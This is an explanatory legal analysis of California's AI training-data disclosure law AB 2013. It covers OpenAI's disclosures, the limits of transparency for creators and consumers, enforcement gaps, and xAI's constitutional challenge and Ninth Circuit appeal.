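| Dates | Collection from about 2018 to the present | Web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026, with some data as late as August 2026 |
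| Models that made the synthetic data | None named | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialized models |

The two starting dates are hard to reconcile. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the European date may include pages that someone else crawled. But item 10 of the California law covers the period in which the data "were collected" and does not limit this to collection by the developer. If OpenAI trained its public systems on pages that others had gathered before 2018, the period it gave for California starts too late.

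Answers on the template can still be vague. OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as academic repositories and government resources, where the template calls for the most relevant domain names. It also ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. Open Future criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges. OpenAI ticked the top range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and so did xAI for Grok 4.5, so the form can't show which company used more text.

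Still, the European summary is far more informative, which suggests that OpenAI's California page could reasonably be more specific. Californians can read the European document too, but the California page doesn't mention it and refers them to OpenAI's system cards instead.

### Individuals and creators

None of these documents would tell an illustrator whether a developer had trained on her drawings. Shen and colleagues explain why by dividing transparency into two levels. The first is documentation: information about the data themselves, such as their size and whether they contain personal information, and about the supply chain, such as who collected the data and under what license. The second is access to the data, which comes in three forms:

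- membership access, where someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the dataset
- subset access, where outsiders can examine a sample
- full access to everything used in one or more stages of development

All twelve items in AB 2013 belong to the first level. Shen and colleagues worked out the least disclosure that would serve each purpose people give for data transparency. Documentation is enough to learn that a dataset contains personal information in general, or to check what a developer did to improve quality. People who want to know whether a model learned from their name, face or novel need membership access. An auditor who wants to test whether the data represent the population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues therefore conclude that the posted summaries are too vague to guarantee any protection of privacy or copyright.

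Membership access would be costly to provide and could reveal how a company builds its models. It would also require deciding what counts as the same work, since a search for exact matches would miss a cropped drawing or a translated paragraph. Testing the finished model is no substitute, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in their training data. So if a chatbot produces a sentence from a novel, that does not prove the developer used the book.

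AB 412, a separate California bill, would let owners of registered works ask a developer which of those works it had used, and would require the developer to answer within 30 days. The Senate's privacy committee passed the bill by 6 votes to 2, and it then came before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 June 2026.

### Consumers

Irwin's stated aim for AB 2013 was to help consumers choose between systems and allow for their weaknesses. Senate staff had privacy and copyright in mind, but Irwin's aim was more modest, so it would be unfair to judge the law only by whether it helps illustrators and novelists.

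Julius Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives examples of how general information could help with this. The dates of the data can show where a model's answers may be out of date. The sources may point to likely biases and the risk that somebody has planted harmful material for a model to learn from. He adds that some risks may emerge only after publication, just as scientists may discover that a listed ingredient is toxic.

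These are good reasons to publish specific information, but the large developers have mostly not done so. A customer choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would learn that all three companies use public web content, other people's data, their users' data and synthetic data, and that some of it is probably copyrighted or personal. The remaining differences, such as "billions" versus "trillions", are mostly in drafting. The lack of detail is partly because of the law's design. For example, no item clearly requires developers to report the sex or age of the people in their data, which a clinic would want to know if it worried that its software had learned mainly from men's records.

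Even precise summaries might not give consumers much of a choice. Shen and colleagues suggest that every model that writes news well may need to train on copyrighted news, which would leave a reader who objects with no alternative. They expect more from journalists, academics and nonprofits, who have the time to interpret disclosures for everyone else. Johnston's article is a small example. He learned almost nothing about Anthropic's data from its disclosure, but he could check the company's public statements against the court record and its own technical documents.

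## How can the law be enforced, and is it constitutional?

AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation, but it sets no penalty for those that don't. It names no agency to enforce the duty, prescribes no standard format, and does not require anyone to audit the documentation against the training data. It also has no exemption for trade secrets. SB 53, a later California law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, does let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

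### The Unfair Competition Law

In an April 2024 analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected AB 2013 to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts treat a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful practice. A developer that posts no summary could therefore be sued under that law, even though AB 2013 never mentions it.

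The Attorney General, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers can bring such a suit. They can ask a court to order the developer to post the summary and pay a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 does not specify what counts as one violation. If each undocumented system counts as one violation, the penalty would hardly matter to Google. If each Californian user does, the maximum for a system with a million users in the state would be $2.5 billion, although a judge could set a much lower figure.

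People probably can't use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce AB 2013 against government developers, because California courts have held that nobody can sue a public body under it. If a county built a chatbot for permit questions and didn't post the required summary of its training data, a resident would have to ask a court to order the county to post it. The county would face no penalty.

Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. They can win only an injunction or restitution, which is the return of money the defendant took from them. Someone who uses a free chatbot has usually lost nothing. A subscriber might argue that she would have cancelled if an honest summary had mentioned pirated books, but she would have to show that she paid the subscription fee because the summary was missing. An illustrator whose drawings were copied has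 a weaker case, because any loss of income resulted from the copying and not from the developer's failure to disclose it. She would do better to sue under copyright law.

In 2024, the industry coalition asked the committee to rule out private suits expressly. The staff replied that this was unnecessary because bills generally set out what they permit or require and don't list actions that nobody is meant to take. That didn't address the coalition's concern, because the staff had just predicted that the bill would be enforced under a law that already allows private suits, so a bill that didn't mention them would allow them. Still, the requirement of economic loss gives industry much of the protection it wanted.

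The governor's proposed 2025–26 budget would give the state Department of Justice one position and $340,000 to implement AB 2013, and $329,000 a year after that, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The money would come from a fund that holds penalties from unfair competition and false advertising cases. One employee could check whether the main developers had posted a disclosure, but could hardly investigate whether it was true.

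In January 2026, Sokhansanj reported that the Attorney General had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. On 30 November, Popular AI still described an enforcement action only as something a developer could face.

By contrast, the European Commission has been able to enforce its template since August 2026 by fining developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

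### xAI sues

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It posted a limited disclosure the next day and said that this revealed no trade secrets. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case proceeded.

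California argued that xAI lacked standing, meaning it had no real injury to bring before a court. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only partly and plainly wanted to disclose no more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it, PPC Land reports. Even after Bernal ordered the state to provide more information, xAI complained that the state had not properly said whether it planned any enforcement, according to *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026).

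The state had good reason to avoid saying clearly whether xAI's short disclosure complied with the law. If Bonta had accepted it, xAI would have had little left to sue over, but all other developers would have learned how little they could post. Rejecting it would have supported xAI's claim that the law demands more than the company can safely reveal.

### The trade secrets claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule.

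xAI argues that its datasets and the way it uses them are trade secrets, and that publication would destroy their value. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint as saying they are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later brief, the company added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish.

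Judge Bernal agreed with California that the claim was too abstract. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. xAI could still try to prove that its own datasets are, since courts often let companies file confidential details under seal.

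The company makes two versions of this claim. The first is that California is simply appropriating its property. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets, and doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any trade secrets. For example, a developer can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing its filtering rule.

The other version of the takings argument is that the law interferes with xAI's property so severely that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic harm, the law's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in developing it. xAI's most useful precedent is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of cigarette ingredients. But that law required a list of each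 brand's additives in order of quantity, which is much closer to a recipe than anything AB 2013 clearly requires.

AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, which helps xAI's case. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that a developer who dislikes it can stay out. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for older models, because their developers can no longer make that choice. xAI says it had operated for a full year before it learned of the rules.

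That argument doesn't cover every version of Grok, because xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, after Newsom signed the bill in September 2024. *Monsanto* also suggests that surprise alone isn't enough. The Supreme Court protected data that Monsanto had submitted while a federal statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality, but not data submitted before that guarantee or after Congress changed the rules. California never gave xAI a comparable guarantee about training data, so xAI can rely only on the general protection of trade secrets, which is a weaker basis for expecting no disclosure law.

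### The free speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. xAI argues that AB 2013 unlawfully compels it to speak about how it builds Grok. The result may depend on which of three tests the courts apply.

| Test | What California must show | Who favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
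| Intermediate scrutiny | A law that directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* test | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient of the three tests, and xAI argues that it does not apply. PPC Land mistakenly reports that the test is stricter than intermediate scrutiny and that xAI wanted it.

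xAI argues that the law should face strict scrutiny. It says the disclosures are not commercial speech, because they don't propose a sale and the company has no economic reason to make them. It also says that the exemptions show the law discriminates by content, and that the law's real purpose was to combat bias in AI. California answers that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, which people can use to compare systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from.

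Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they may decide to use. He rejected xAI's argument about bias, noting that the language xAI relied on came from the California Labor Federation, not from the statute or any legislator. Irwin and the committees' staff did worry about bias, but helping customers find out about possible bias is different from telling a developer what its model may say.

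Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that joined 28 scholars and groups in filing a brief supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient lists. It notes that drug manufacturers also have no economic reason to publish side effects, yet courts treat those warnings as commercial speech. The group adds that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing the trade secrets claim in February.

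xAI's closest precedent on speech is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California disclosure law. That law required social media companies to explain whether and how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. The nonprofit argues that those companies had to reveal opinions on political questions, whereas AB 2013 asks for facts about data. This seems right for nearly all of the twelve items. A developer needs some judgment to explain how its datasets further a system's "intended purpose", but it does not need to take a political position.

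Applying intermediate scrutiny, Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was less sure whether the law was more extensive than necessary, because there was still little evidence, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim.

The large developers' vague disclosures make the law harder for the state to defend. If such disclosures are enough to comply, the law burdens xAI very little but also does little for consumers. If the law requires much more detail, it helps consumers more but strengthens xAI's objections about secrecy and burden.

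### The vagueness claim

A law can be unconstitutional if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI objects that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that a company can't know when it has disclosed enough because the law's list of required disclosures is expressly incomplete. California says the law requires only high-level descriptions, but that doesn't settle how general they may be.

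Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that an incomplete list can still give fair warning. xAI had asked whether the law covers systems a company licenses from someone else, but it hadn't alleged that it operated any, so the judge left that question for another case or a later stage of this one.

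His answer is more convincing for "dataset" than for "data point", because it is unclear what counts as one data point. But a term can have several sensible meanings without being unconstitutional. "High-level summary" is more troublesome, because xAI and California disagree about how much detail it requires.

### Why Bernal refused to block the law

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favor blocking the law. Judge Bernal denied xAI's request on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three claims. The "distinct possibility" he noted on speech did not meet that standard.

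The state Department of Justice called the decision a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). But Mondaq notes that the judge did not rule that the law was constitutional. xAI could return with specific evidence about its datasets, and California would have to defend the law's breadth on a fuller record. Neither side can do much of that yet, because Bernal later paused the case until the appeal is over.

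### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where the case is No. 26-1591. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

The brief's more substantial argument concerns "consumer curiosity". According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says this was the only interest California had asserted, and that Bernal acknowledged it was insufficient but denied the injunction anyway, speculating that the state might later justify the law. In 1996, a federal appeals court in New York held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify a Vermont law on labeling milk from hormone-treated cows, and blocked the law.

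This may be xAI's best argument. In free speech cases, once a challenger shows that a law probably burdens its speech, the government generally has to justify the law, even at this early stage. If that rule applies here, thin evidence about whether AB 2013 is broader than necessary should count against California, not xAI. The state can avoid much of this problem if the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, which doesn't require the state to show that the law is no broader than necessary.

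California filed its response on 15 July. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's argument that facts that help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech". He is asking the court to uphold Bernal's decision but apply the more lenient test.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state a week later. In one of them, summarized in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for a relaxed standard when a transparency law helps accurate information about commercial products circulate. The institute's support is notable because it usually defends free speech against government. It asks the court to uphold the ruling only on the free speech claim, so its brief does not directly help California on trade secrets.

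The groups are also worried about other AI transparency laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free speech ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The headline overstates the threat, since the article says a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that joined a brief, said xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

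The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Popular AI, relying on a Reuters report, says that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question identifies a real weakness in the state's case. Almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer, so the state could use informed choice alone to justify making a company publish its suppliers' names or its engineers' notes. California's best answer is probably that *Zauderer* already limits this power by requiring disclosures to be factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. However, a judge's question is poor evidence of how she will vote.

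Nine days earlier, the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. It allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. That case also raised questions about compelled speech and factual commercial disclosures. The ruling is somewhat encouraging for California because a developer's account of its own training data looks more like a report of its own emissions than a prediction of financial risk, but it also shows that the court is willing to block parts of a disclosure law.

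The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision in xAI's appeal by 28 November 2026, and developers still had to comply with AB 2013. The appeal is only about temporary relief for xAI, so a win would not by itself exempt other developers.

### Could federal law override AB 2013?

Congress could preempt the law by passing a federal statute that displaces it. In June 2025, the Senate considered a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Bonta joined other privacy regulators in urging senators to remove the ban, as MLex's *California AG, Consortium of Privacy Regulators strongly oppose ban on state AI* (2025) reports. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

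President Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also requires the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, and xAI would say AB 2013 is one of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to act.

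In August 2026, the Justice Department supported xAI against another state, filing in favor of the company's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" AI, which makes fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The filing does not change anyone's duties under AB 2013.
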